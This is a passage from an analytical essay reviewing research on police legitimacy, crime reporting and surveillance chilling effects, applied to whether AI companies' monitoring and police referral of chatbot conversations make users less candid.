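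More troublingly, concerns about law enforcement had led 20% of respondents to change, somewhat or a great deal, how often they went to group prayers, 22% to change how they dressed in public, and 26% to change their travel. These changes did not predict whether people would alert the police, so a person can avoid the mosque for fear of the police and still be willing to report a bomb plot to them. An AI company that counted only user reports could miss a good deal of self-censorship.

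### London and Australia

The researchers repeated the survey with 300 Muslims in London in early 2010. *Mechanisms for Eliciting Cooperation in Counterterrorism Policing* (Huq, Tyler and Schulhofer, 2011) reports that perceived fairness again predicted both kinds of cooperation better than beliefs about the threat or police effectiveness did. Legitimacy did not correlate with cooperation in London, though it had correlated weakly in New York, at 0.26 with general cooperation and 0.31 with alerting.

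This is a problem for the middle step of Tyler's theory, though not for the claim that fairness matters. Londoners who thought the police were fair were more willing to help them, and their views on whether the police were entitled to obedience seem to have made no difference. Measurement may be part of the explanation. The New York researchers built their legitimacy scale from eight questions, some about trust in the police and some about the duty to obey them, and the answers were not very consistent with one another (an alpha of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect consistency). A noisy scale makes real relationships look weaker than they are. Another possible explanation is that people help a fair authority simply because it is fair.

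In 2014, interviewers surveyed 800 Muslims in Brisbane, Melbourne and Sydney for Cherney and Murphy. They asked questions such as whether respondents felt at risk of being accused of terrorism because of their faith. Three quarters of respondents reported a strong sense that the authorities and the public were targeting their community. Those who felt more targeted were less willing to work with the police against terrorism or report suspicious activity.

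Cherney and Murphy then added perceived fairness to the analysis. For working with the police, the coefficient for feeling targeted shrank from −0.23 to −0.04 and was no longer statistically significant. For reporting suspicious activity, it shrank from −0.31 to −0.11 but remained significant. Fairness had large coefficients, 0.61 for working with the police and 0.66 for reporting. Using survey data from 800 Australian Muslims, Madon, Murphy and Cherney (2017) also found in *Promoting community collaboration in counterterrorism* that fair treatment mattered to people's willingness to work with the police.

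Cherney and Murphy conclude that procedural justice can act as a buffer against the effects of feeling targeted. Their analysis doesn't quite support that. A buffer would mean that feeling targeted does less damage among people whom the police treat fairly. To test for one, they would have had to compare the effect of feeling targeted between people who saw the police as fair and people who did not. They found that the effect mostly disappears once the model includes fairness, but one would also expect this if targeting people convinced them that the police were unfair. In that case, treating people more politely would help only to a limited extent, because the targeting itself would be the injustice. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it added a good appeals process to an intrusive monitoring system and assumed that the process made up for the intrusion.

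The coefficients also look suspiciously large. Perceived fairness and trust in the police correlated at 0.82, so the two sets of questions may largely have measured the same general opinion of the police. Only 18% of the eligible people the researchers tried to recruit took part. The researchers suspect that wariness of outsiders was one reason. If so, the people most afraid of the authorities would be missing from the data.

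People with more police contact in the past year were less willing to cooperate, even after the adjustment for fairness. In *The Consequences of Being an Object of Suspicion*, Tyler, Jackson and Mentovich (2015) use proactive police stops to explain why Americans' trust in the police barely rose over decades when violent crime fell sharply and the police became more professional. If being under suspicion does harm in itself, false flags would lose an AI company some cooperation even if its reviewers handled every one courteously.

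### Legitimacy as a dialogue

The criminologists Anthony Bottoms and Justice Tankebe argue that Tyler's approach oversimplifies legitimacy. In *Beyond Procedural Justice* (2012), they describe legitimacy as a continuing dialogue in which an authority claims the right to rule, its audiences accept or dispute the claim, and the authority adjusts its claim in response. Audiences judge whether the authority is courteous and even-handed, but also whether it keeps to the law, distributes its services and burdens fairly, and does its job well. A feeling of duty to obey isn't enough to show that people consider an authority legitimate, since they may obey out of fear or because they see no alternative.

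This description captures the history of OpenAI's referral policy better than a single survey score does. One group objected that the company might report users to the police, another objected after the Tumbler Ridge killings that it had not reported one, and the company loosened its criteria for referral over that period. Polite treatment could not have satisfied both groups. Effectiveness clearly mattered to the second group, even though it predicted very little in New York.

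Tankebe's work in Ghana is another reason to doubt that Tyler's theory holds everywhere. Tyler and colleagues describe this work as showing that colonial rule left Ghanaians with an instrumental relationship to the police, in which fairness and legitimacy matter less. AI companies have users in almost every country, so a policy that earns cooperation in some countries may not earn it in others.

In *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, David Thacher accepts that fair treatment can reduce the need for force, but worries that reforming how police treat people distracts from the more urgent question of when they should use their power at all. AI companies could easily make the same mistake. OpenAI, for example, could explain each referral kindly and still refer too many harmless people. Even if the explanations made users more cooperative, the policy would be no more justified.

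### How far the police research applies to AI companies

An AI company is a private business that its users can leave. People can't easily choose another police force, which is part of why it matters whether they think their police are entitled to give orders. The survey statement "It is our duty to obey" makes little sense when applied to ChatGPT. A user who dislikes the monitoring can switch to a competitor or run a model on her own computer, where no company reads what she types. The company then loses whatever she would have told it and may never learn why she left. Benefits and drawbacks therefore matter more than they did in the police surveys, because users choose to stay for the sake of a useful product.

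Legitimacy still matters when a company acts on behalf of the public. Most people probably accept that a business can close an account, much as a bar can refuse to serve a customer. Sending a conversation to the police is closer to what a state does, and users could reasonably expect more justification for it.

Much of what Tyler and others measured also concerns personal treatment, such as whether officers listen and show respect, but most users never deal with anyone at OpenAI. Those who do may only get a warning or an email about a ban. Researchers have tested procedural justice on social media, where the contact is just as impersonal, but a chatbot is courteous and appears to listen. We can't tell from the police surveys whether users will give the company credit for that or feel more betrayed because of it when they learn that reviewers have read the conversation.

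Australian police have a way to ease this conflict that AI companies lack. According to Cherney and Murphy, the liaison officers whom the Australian Federal Police send to Muslim communities never seek intelligence about threats or individuals, because that would put their relationships at risk. After major arrests, the officers meet community leaders to explain what happened and take questions. An AI company could hold similar meetings, but it would find it much harder to separate helping users from monitoring them, because its software scans the same words that users type to get help.

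Most monitoring of chatbots is also invisible and covers everyone, whereas the Muslims in these surveys believed that the authorities had singled them out for their faith. Universal scanning should be less insulting, just as people mind an airport metal detector less than an officer who pulls them out of the queue. But users who often type alarming things for innocent reasons are more likely to be flagged than others, and they may come to feel like suspects even if they never are flagged. Cherney and Murphy note that people can feel targeted because of what they see happen to others, and far more users see a news story about an arrest than have their own chats reviewed.

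The two settings differ most in what cooperation means. The New York researchers asked people whether they would report somebody else, not whether they would tell the police about their own violent thoughts. Few people would do that, however fair they considered the police. The results are therefore more useful for predicting whether users will report other people's misuse than whether they will be candid about themselves. Users also have an immediate reason to be candid with a chatbot. A man who tells ChatGPT how much he drinks wants advice about drinking, and he may never have wondered whether OpenAI is entitled to make rules.

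## Whether loss of trust in police reduces crime reporting

People's opinions of the police poorly predict whether they will call them. When Lawrence Bobo and Victor Thompson asked people whether they would report a burglary at their own home, 93% of Black respondents and 90% of white respondents said yes. Only 35% of the Black respondents expected the police to take them seriously, compared with 60% of the white respondents. Tyler's surveys measured only intentions, whereas police records show what people did. But the number of calls also depends on how much crime there is, and researchers have spent a decade arguing about how to separate that from people's willingness to report it.

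### The dispute over Milwaukee

In October 2004, off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. The doctor who admitted him photographed his injuries because they were too extensive to describe in writing. Most of the city learned of the beating on February 6, 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* printed one of the photographs on its front page. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) used records of 911 emergency calls to find out whether people reported less crime afterwards. They counted weekly calls about crime from each of 596 small neighbourhoods between March 2004 and December 2005.

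Their method, an interrupted time series, estimates the trend before an event and extends it past the event. The gap between that line and the later calls is the estimated effect. In simplified form, their model was:

log(expected calls) = a + b × (week) + c × (after the story) + d × (weeks since the story) + e × (weeks since the story)²

Here c is a sudden change, d is a gradual change, and e lets the gradual change level off or reverse. The model also adjusted for recorded crime, the month and lasting differences between neighbourhoods.

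Calls fell gradually below the extended trend rather than dropping suddenly, as c was close to zero, and took more than a year to return to it. The researchers estimated a total loss of about 22,200 calls. People made about 110,000 calls in that period, so roughly one in six expected calls was missing, and 56% of the missing calls would have come from mostly Black neighbourhoods. Calls about car accidents, which have little to do with trust in the police, rose over the same months, so a general problem with the 911 system is unlikely to explain the fall. In Black neighbourhoods, calls had not changed in the weeks after the beating, when few people knew about it, so if the finding is right, the publicity caused the later fall.

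Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, repeated the analysis and found that the result depended on the last week of the data, a large outlier 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the same model showed no statistically significant effect on total calls or on calls about violent crime. One week can matter so much because the model includes a squared term. With no later weeks to offset it, an odd value in the final week can change the whole fitted curve, including the part that covers the first few months. Zoorob also used methods that don't rely on weeks long after the story and found no decline in Black neighbourhoods, in white neighbourhoods or in the city as a whole. A plain graph also showed that calls were stable around the date of the story.

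In their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020), Desmond and colleagues acknowledged the outlier Zoorob had found and agreed that calls had stayed fairly flat. They pointed out that the story appeared in February, when crime is at its lowest. Crime rose as the weather warmed, but calls did not rise at the same rate, so people may have been reporting a smaller share of it. They removed the outlier, added each week's average temperature to the model and again found a significant decline, but this time calls returned to the expected level within a few months instead of more than a year.

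The two sides agree on how many calls people made but not on how many they would have made if the newspaper had never printed the story. Comparing the weeks just before and after the story works only if nothing else was about to change, which is a risky assumption at the end of winter. The reply depends on a good estimate of how much calls normally rise in spring, but the study period covers just eleven months before the story, so it includes only one earlier spring. The original estimate also relied heavily on extrapolation. Before the story, adjusted calls were rising by about 0.4% a week, which adds up to about 18% over 47 weeks, so many of the 22,200 missing calls were part of a projected increase that did not happen.

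Adding temperature was sensible, and the new models fitted the data better. But the researchers added it after a critic had overturned their first result, so the new result deserves less weight than if they had planned to include temperature from the start. Crime reporting may still have fallen for a few months. The figure of 22,200 is probably too high even if the revised model is right, because the researchers assumed a much longer decline when they calculated it.

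The evidence from other cases is mixed. In the original study, calls in Milwaukee also fell after news of another local beating and after New York police killed Sean Bell in 2006, but they rose after a transit officer killed Oscar Grant in Oakland in 2009. A preprint, *Police Legitimacy and Citizen Coproduction* (2020), covers 25 well-publicised cases of police brutality in 22 cities and reports little evidence that they reduced 911 calls. However, it may have missed a real effect, because the number of calls can stay the same if crime rises while people become less willing to report it.

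### Calls per gunshot after George Floyd's murder

Many American cities have microphones on buildings that detect gunfire, which provides a measure of crime that does not depend on anyone reporting it. In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2025) divided the number of 911 calls by the number of detected gunshots in 13 cities during 2020, using 12.1 million calls and 55,523 shots. Cities where more people disliked the police had fewer calls per gunshot, while calls per resident were almost unrelated to opinions of the police.

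In May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and the video spread around the world. In the following weeks, detected gunshots more than doubled, while calls to the police fell by nearly 25%. Calls per gunshot fell by more than half and stayed low until the end of the year. This decline was about as large in mostly white neighbourhoods as in mostly Black and Hispanic ones.

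A drop in 911 calls per gunshot can overstate how much less willing people are to call the police. If gunfire doubles and people make the same number of calls, calls per gunshot halve. Most 911 calls have nothing to do with guns, so there is no reason to expect total calls to double too. Ang and colleagues tried several other measures, and the size of the decline depends a good deal on which one is used.

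| Measure | Daily average over the period | Change after the murder | Change as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls per gunshot | 151 | −95 | −63% |
| Calls by civilians per gunshot | 118 | −67 | −57% |
| Calls about gunfire per gunshot | 1.03 | −0.23 | −22% |
| All calls per person shot | 720 | −538 | −75% |

The third measure, which fell by about a fifth, is the most convincing because it compares gunshots with calls about gunshots. Even that drop may overstate the change in attitudes, since neighbours who hear shots every night may stop calling about each one. The result in the first row shrinks to about 31% once the researchers adjust for earlier trends, the season and how much time people spent at home during the pandemic.

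An article in City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, objected that the study's results may reflect a decline in policing instead of a decline in trust. Arrests in Minneapolis did fall by 61% after the murder. Ang and colleagues answered part of this objection by leaving out calls that officers start themselves, such as traffic stops. They also checked response times in three cities and found that they hardly changed. But less policing could also have increased gunfire, and they acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

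They also used the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which interviewers ask a large sample of Americans about crimes against them, including crimes they never reported. This is better evidence because each case is a crime that somebody experienced. Over the whole period, before and after the murder, victims gave distrust of the police as the main reason for not reporting in 8.4% of incidents. The share was about 1.5 percentage points higher after the murder than before. Victims did not become more likely to say that they hadn't reported a crime because it was private or minor. An increase of 1.5 points is plausible and worth worrying about, but it is far smaller than the headline decline of 50%. The distrust category also includes victims who thought the police would be ineffective, so concerns about fairness may explain only part of the increase.

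The effect seems to require a lot of publicity. Calls per gunshot fell after an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, in the two cities with data from that year. They did not visibly fall after the five police killings that Americans searched for most in the year before Floyd's murder. The fall after Floyd's murder did not reverse in the weeks after a jury convicted his murderer in April 2021, although the data end too soon to rule out a slower recovery. For an AI company, one notorious referral might therefore do more damage than hundreds that nobody hears about, and a later apology might not repair it.

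### Immigration enforcement in Dallas

Victims can also choose not to report crimes because they fear what another authority will do with the information. From 2008, the federal programme Secure Communities sent the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested to immigration authorities. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which deports people, could then ask the local jail to hold them. In a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 Latinos, 44% said they would be less likely to call the police after a crime because officers might ask about their immigration status or that of people they knew.

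In July 2015, the government replaced Secure Communities with the Priority Enforcement Program, under which ICE concentrated on people convicted of serious crimes. Jácome (2022), in *The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting*, studied the effects in Dallas, where about 40% of residents are Hispanic. She expected victims to report a crime when the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, including the risk that the police would discover that the victim, or somebody close to them, was in the country illegally. The change reduced that risk without relaxing enforcement against serious offenders, so it was a fairly clean test of whether fear had stopped victims from reporting crimes.

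Jácome compared the change in reports from Hispanic residents with the change in reports from other residents of the same neighbourhoods. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a hot summer. Reports of violent and property crime by Hispanic residents rose by about 4%. The average neighbourhood had 15 such reports every three months, so the increase was 0.6 reports per neighbourhood in each three-month period, or roughly 1,200 across about 340 neighbourhoods over the programme's year and a half.

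A rise in crime by Hispanic offenders is unlikely to explain the increase in reports, because Jácome found that the Hispanic share of arrested people and suspects stayed about the same. Jácome also found no sudden growth in the Hispanic population. If offenders committed fewer crimes against people who had become more likely to report them, willingness to report rose by more than 4%. The 4% figure is an average across Hispanic residents, and only 20–25% of Hispanic people in Dallas County were in the country illegally. If they alone had changed their behaviour, their reports would have risen by about 16–20%, although relatives and neighbours probably responded too.

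The introduction of Secure Communities, an immigration enforcement programme, made Hispanic victims across the country less likely to report crimes. The programme reached different counties at different times between 2008 and 2013, and *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2026) compares counties that already had it with counties that did not. The study uses the victimisation survey, which includes crimes that were never reported to the police. Hispanic victims became 30% less likely to report a crime, according to NBER's *Increased Immigration Enforcement and the Public Safety of Hispanics*, a summary of an earlier version of the study. The researchers' brief for the Cato Institute (2024) adds that the share of Hispanic people who became victims rose by 16%, or 1.3 million additional crimes in two years, but did not change for other people.

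The number of crimes reported to the police did not change, because there was more crime and victims reported less of it. A police chief who looked only at reports would have concluded that the programme had done no harm. The estimates of 16% more crime and 30% less reporting do not cancel exactly. Together they imply about 19% fewer reports, so neither is precise. The researchers also calculate that a 10% fall in reporting increases offending by 7.9%, presumably because offenders notice that they are less likely to get caught. An AI company could make the police chief's mistake if it treated a steady number of flags as proof that users were still candid, because an increase in dangerous users could offset a drop in candour.

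These two studies are the best evidence that people withhold information from the police when reporting becomes risky, but it is less clear that they show an effect of trust. The same police force took the calls in Dallas before and after July 2015, and nothing suggests that its officers became more courteous. The likely consequence of a call did change, which fits the instrumental account, in which people weigh gains and losses, at least as well as it fits Tyler's.

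A chatbot user who has no complaint about OpenAI but is afraid of the police is also in a similar position. Limiting what the company passes on could reassure that user, much as the narrower programme seems to have reassured victims in Dallas. However, a burglary victim reports somebody else's crime and risks exposure over a separate matter, while the user's own message might lead to a police visit. The deterrent is therefore probably stronger for chatbot users, though the Dallas data cannot confirm this.

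### Trials that changed how police behave

Neither kind of study shows whether treating people more fairly makes them more helpful. To test this, researchers need to change how officers behave in some places but not others and compare the results. The first large trial of this kind took place at roadside breath tests in Queensland, Australia, between December 2009 and June 2010. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned 60 police operations to two approaches, 30 to each.

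In the ordinary operations, officers said little beyond how to blow into the device, and encounters averaged about 20 seconds. In the others, officers followed a script based on the four elements of procedural justice. They explained that they had chosen the driver at random, talked about deaths from drink-driving, invited questions and thanked the driver. Officers then handed out paper surveys, about 400 at each ordinary operation and 300 at each scripted one.

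Drivers who heard the script were 1.24 times as likely to say that their views on drinking and driving had changed. They were also more satisfied with the police during the encounter, by 0.18 standard deviations, and reported more compliance, by 0.07 standard deviations. These effects are small. A randomly chosen driver who heard the script would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen driver who did not about 55% of the time, and would report more compliance about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Few drivers returned the survey, and all the outcomes were self-reported. The trial did not follow drivers to see whether they later obeyed the law or reported a crime.

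Police Scotland tried a similar approach during its road safety campaign in December 2013. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) describes how officers gave drivers key messages about fairness and a leaflet. The messages did not improve trust in the police or their legitimacy, and drivers' satisfaction with how officers had treated them fell relative to that of drivers stopped in the usual way. MacQueen and Bradford later attributed part of the failure to poor communication within the force, which left officers unclear about what they were supposed to do. This explanation is plausible, but a policy that works only when every officer understands and believes in it will often fail. Drivers can presumably tell when an officer is being polite from a script, and users may likewise notice when the sympathetic phrases in a ban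 notice are scripted.

In 2022, David Weisburd and colleagues published a more ambitious trial in 120 crime hot spots, small areas with a lot of crime, in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of the officers assigned to these hot spots took a 40-hour course in procedural justice, and the others did not. The trained officers treated people more fairly, according to observers, and made far fewer arrests. Recorded crime in their hot spots fell by 14% relative to the others. Residents there also became less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. However, residents' opinions of how fair or legitimate the police were did not differ significantly between the two groups of hot spots.

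This result supports the training but doesn't fit the theory well. If fair treatment reduces crime by making the police more legitimate, legitimacy should have risen too. Perhaps the surveys were too small to detect a rise, or residents hadn't yet noticed the fairer treatment. Crime may also have fallen for another reason, such as officers spending less time on arrests and more on the street.

Queensland police also tested fair treatment in writing, which is closer to how AI companies deal with users. When cameras caught about 16,000 drivers speeding, a random half received a letter with their fine explaining how the state sets speed limits and what it does with the money. Drivers aged 25 and over who got the letter were 11% less likely to receive another speeding fine in the following year. The letter did not change repeat speeding among younger drivers, and it did not reduce other traffic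 offences in either age group. It is encouraging that a letter sent after automated detection can change behaviour, but obeying a speed limit is very different from volunteering information.

### Whether fairness causes cooperation

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep have argued since 2017 that the link between perceived fairness and obeying the law may not be causal. People's existing attitudes may explain both, as with the New York survey, and so may their neighbourhood or upbringing. If so, surveys would show a strong correlation even if making officers much more courteous had no effect on crime. Nagin and Telep mostly wrote about compliance, but the objection applies equally to cooperation. Telep later helped run the hot-spots trial, which is the sort of evidence he and Nagin had asked for.

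Tyler replied in 2017 that the critics were rushing to judgment. He thinks the experiments and the studies that follow people over time support the theory, as the surveys do, and that public trust in the police is worth having even if it doesn't reduce crime. He also co-wrote Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues' *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, which uses the Queensland data. Because of the random assignment in that experiment, drivers' earlier opinions can't explain the difference between the groups. This resolves the objection for the first step of the theory but not for the later steps.

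Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have not closed this gap. Two from 2019, both by Glenn Walters and Colin Bolger, found that people who see the police as fair also tend to see them as legitimate, and that legitimacy predicts willingness to cooperate. But the direct link between perceived fairness and compliance was fairly weak, and it disappeared in studies that followed the same people over time, which should show it most clearly if perceived fairness leads to compliance. Pooling more surveys taken at a single moment would measure the correlation more precisely but would not show what causes it.

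The evidence for Tyler's chain therefore gets weaker with each step. Fair treatment can make people slightly happier with an encounter, at least when officers carry it out properly. Whether a better encounter changes what people think of the police in general is much less certain, since the Scottish and hot-spots trials did not show that it does. The evidence for the last step, from legitimacy to reporting a crime, is almost entirely correlational, because none of these trials measured whether people called the police more often.

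The evidence that consequences affect reporting is stronger. Victims reported less when calling the police became more likely to lead to deportation, and more when that risk fell. An AI company that wants its users to stay candid should probably consider which conversations it sends to the police before it considers how kindly to word the notice.

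## Whether people say less to a chatbot they know is monitored

A chilling effect is a fall in lawful speech or inquiry that happens because people expect to be watched or punished. Immigration enforcement in Dallas seems to have deterred victims who knew what a call to the police could lead to and had something to lose. Monitoring can likewise change what a chatbot user types only if she knows about it, expects it to hurt her in some way, and can either leave something out or ask elsewhere. Somebody asking about a rash may know that staff can read the chat and not care. A man who is ashamed of how much he drinks may care a good deal, but tell the chatbot anyway if he has nobody else to ask.

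For more than a decade, researchers have looked for this effect in web searches and encyclopedia reading. The evidence on chatbots is newer and consists mostly of self-reports from surveys and interviews.

### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden leak

In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), showing that the agency was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. Because so many people heard the news at once, researchers could compare people's online behavior before and after it.

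Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles between January 2012 and August 2014. He chose articles whose subjects matched the Department of Homeland Security's list of terrorism keywords, such as Hamas and ammonium nitrate. Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the leak. He used an interrupted time series, the method from the Milwaukee study, to estimate the immediate change in June 2013.

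| Wikipedia articles | Immediate change in views | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | −34% | Yes |
| The same articles without Hamas | −24% | Yes |
| 30 on terrorism that raised the most privacy concerns | −26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security, such as government agencies | −19% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

More than half of the fall may have had nothing to do with terrorism, since English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views in the same month. Penney therefore attributes about 10 percentage points to the leak. He also points out that views of the terrorism articles fell significantly, while views of the security articles did not. But the two falls were similar in size (26% and 19%), and a small difference can be enough to make one result statistically significant and the other not. The gap is wider (25% against 7%) in a version that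 corrects for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. Part of the fall may also have been a return to normal, since the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the leak.

Whether the effect lasted depends on a single article. The Hamas page had about 72,000 views in a typical month but more than 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. If the analysis includes that page, views dropped in June 2013 and then went on rising much as before. Without it, views rose by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterward. Excluding the page because of the war is reasonable, but as in Milwaukee, the long-term conclusion depends on how one treats an odd value near the end of the data.

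Penney also asked internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), so respondents leaned slightly towards reading about the topics anyway. Monitoring could still deter a minority, which is probably the best interpretation of the Wikipedia figures too.

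Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries around the same date, and had people rate how sensitive each term was. According to the abstract on The Living Library, users became less likely to search for terms that they believed might get them into trouble with the US government. Penney puts the fall at 5%. Tucker says in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014) that there were many reasons to expect no change, including that the leak might not interest most people. The study covers more topics and countries than Penney's, and its smaller estimate is easier to believe. However, Google Trends measures the relative popularity of a search, not the number of people who made it, so the study can't distinguish a few people stopping altogether from many searching slightly less.

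In an experiment with 255 people, journalism professor Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet. She then showed all of them a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State and asked how willing they were to respond. The experiment drew on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them (Wayne State University, *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*). The reminder strengthened this tendency among people who supported surveillance and, to a lesser degree, among those who merely tolerated it (Elektor, *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*). These two groups made up most of the participants.

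In Stoycheff's experiment, the people who accepted the surveillance were the ones who held back, which suggests that seeing monitoring as legitimate may not keep people candid. But Stoycheff asked about speaking in front of friends and acquaintances who might disapprove. A chatbot user has no such audience, so the experiment is better evidence about social media than about private conversations.

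The Wikipedia and Google studies are closer to chatbot use because people read and search alone. But a reader who skips an article about Hamas loses very little, whereas a chatbot user often has a problem to solve and gets worse help by being vague. That should make chatbot users harder to deter. However, they also have more to worry about when they learn that reviewers can read their conversations, because a long conversation can reveal what somebody thinks, fears and intends to do, while a page view reveals only a topic.

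### What users believe and what they type

People who doubt that their conversations are private often confide in chatbots anyway. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% had discussed their finances, and 27% had used it for mental health support.

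Each respondent also rated 30 short scenarios (vignettes) in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the country, the purpose and the kind of conversation. They also varied whether the user had consented, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained personal details. They could then estimate how much each feature mattered by itself.

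Respondents disliked most of the scenarios, rating them 38 out of 100 for appropriateness on average. Sharing conversations without telling the user lowered the rating by 4 points compared with asking for consent, and leaving in personal details lowered it by 2. Telling users without asking them was about as acceptable as asking. Ratings did not differ detectably between hospitals and government agencies as recipients, or between personalising advertising and fighting terrorism as purposes.

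Tran and colleagues suggest that users may object to sharing whoever the recipient is. If so, limiting who sees a conversation would reassure people less than the Dallas findings imply. But the vignettes alone required 60 ratings, and half the respondents finished the entire survey in under 18 minutes. Respondents who skimmed could easily have missed that "a hospital" had become "a government agency". Also, none of the vignettes described a report to the police about the respondent, and disapproving of a hypothetical disclosure is quite different from deciding what to type.

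DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 American adults found a similar mixture of distrust and openness. Only 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, and 39% did not trust them at all. But 32% of those who used AI had told a chatbot something they had kept from someone close to them or from a professional such as a doctor.

Many of these users may not have known enough to hold back. Only 25% of respondents knew that the authorities can subpoena AI chats, and 43% knew none of six facts about how companies handle conversations, including that employees can review them. DuckDuckGo, which published the survey, sells online privacy, including anonymous access to chatbots, and benefits if people conclude that they have confided too much in its competitors. The results are also unweighted and come from an online panel. Low awareness is still plausible, since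 Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice*, found that 267 American chatbot users had low awareness of privacy policies. The openness of people who are unaware of monitoring is weak evidence of how they would behave if they understood it.

Interviews help explain why people who distrust a company still talk to its chatbot. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots such as Replika, which play the part of a friend or partner. The users did not expect the chatbot to judge them and were very open with it, but they took some care over what the company might learn. One shared secrets, but only "medium range" ones.

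Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, most of whom did not believe that a chatbot could care about them. They still disclosed more than they otherwise would have, because the chatbot seemed to understand their situation and helped them. Reminding such users that they are talking to a machine would probably have very little effect, since they do not seem to have forgotten it.

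### When users expect to get into trouble

Users become more careful when they can imagine a specific punishment. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people assigned female at birth who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Fifteen felt comfortable or neutral about using chatbots for such questions, and 11 had given personal details such as symptoms, age or location.

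Abortion was the main exception. Twelve participants raised legal concerns about it, and these were more common in states with a ban. Nine worried that the government could access conversations about reproductive health. Some thought that software might mark a conversation as criminal based on the user's location and certain words, and one described such prompts as possible "red flags". Participants in states without a ban felt safer and trusted the companies more.

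This is probably the best evidence about which chatbot users withhold information, although it comes from a small set of interviews. The same people shared details of their menstrual cycles but hesitated to discuss abortion, which the threat of prosecution can explain and a general dislike of data collection can't. Some participants accepted the risk. One, in a state where abortion was legal, described her bleeding to Gemini during an abortion at home because she needed to know when to worry. Another, in a state with a ban, revealed her location while looking for a clinic for a friend.

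The interviews probably understate how many people stay away from chatbots out of fear, because Kaleva and colleagues recruited only people who had already used one for these questions. Some of those who said they felt comfortable were resigned to losing their privacy and did not necessarily trust the company.

People who risk more by disclosing don't always disclose less. Gumusel and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ users were more likely than others to share certain sensitive information. They may have had more reason to confide in a chatbot that would not judge them, and that may have outweighed the risk.

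A warning shown as people type can change their behaviour, even if they already vaguely know that privacy matters. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students do tasks such as drafting emails in an imitation of ChatGPT. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed limited concern for privacy. In the second, a warning panel interrupted them before they sent a message containing names, addresses or similar details, and they protected more of this information.

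The panel offered buttons for replacing those details, so the warning alone may not explain the change. The panel also always appeared in the second session, when the students had already practised. The students were handling fictional data that the researchers had planted, which is very different from deciding whether to mention one's own violent thoughts.

People can withhold identifying details without making a conversation less useful. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, a chatbot interviewed participants about a sensitive topic. Some could then edit the transcript with AI help, and they disclosed less identifying information than those who could not, with no loss in the quality of their answers. If users responded to monitoring by leaving out a surname or an employer, a provider would lose little that it needs. It would lose much more if a user left out that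 he had bought a gun, but both omissions would count equally in a tally of "privacy-protective behaviour".

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether users disclose less when told that staff may read or report their chats. Cheon and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether knowing about referral policies makes people less likely to seek help. Several related studies make an effect plausible, but they can't be used to determine its size.

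The closest experiment is about a chatbot's memory. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) randomly assigned 127 people to a chatbot that introduced itself either as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation or as a companion that would. Each participant talked to the chatbot on two days, once about hobbies and once about loneliness and relationships.

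| When the topic was loneliness and relationships | Would not remember | Would remember |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with disclosing (1–7) | 5.98 | 5.54 |
| Self-rated honesty (1–7) | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Length of answers (words) | 86 | 73 |

Only the difference in comfort was statistically significant, and it came from people who discussed loneliness on the first day. Those who had already talked about books and music with the companion were about as comfortable with it as others were with the stranger. The difference in length could be chance or a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Almost everyone rated their own honesty near the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement.

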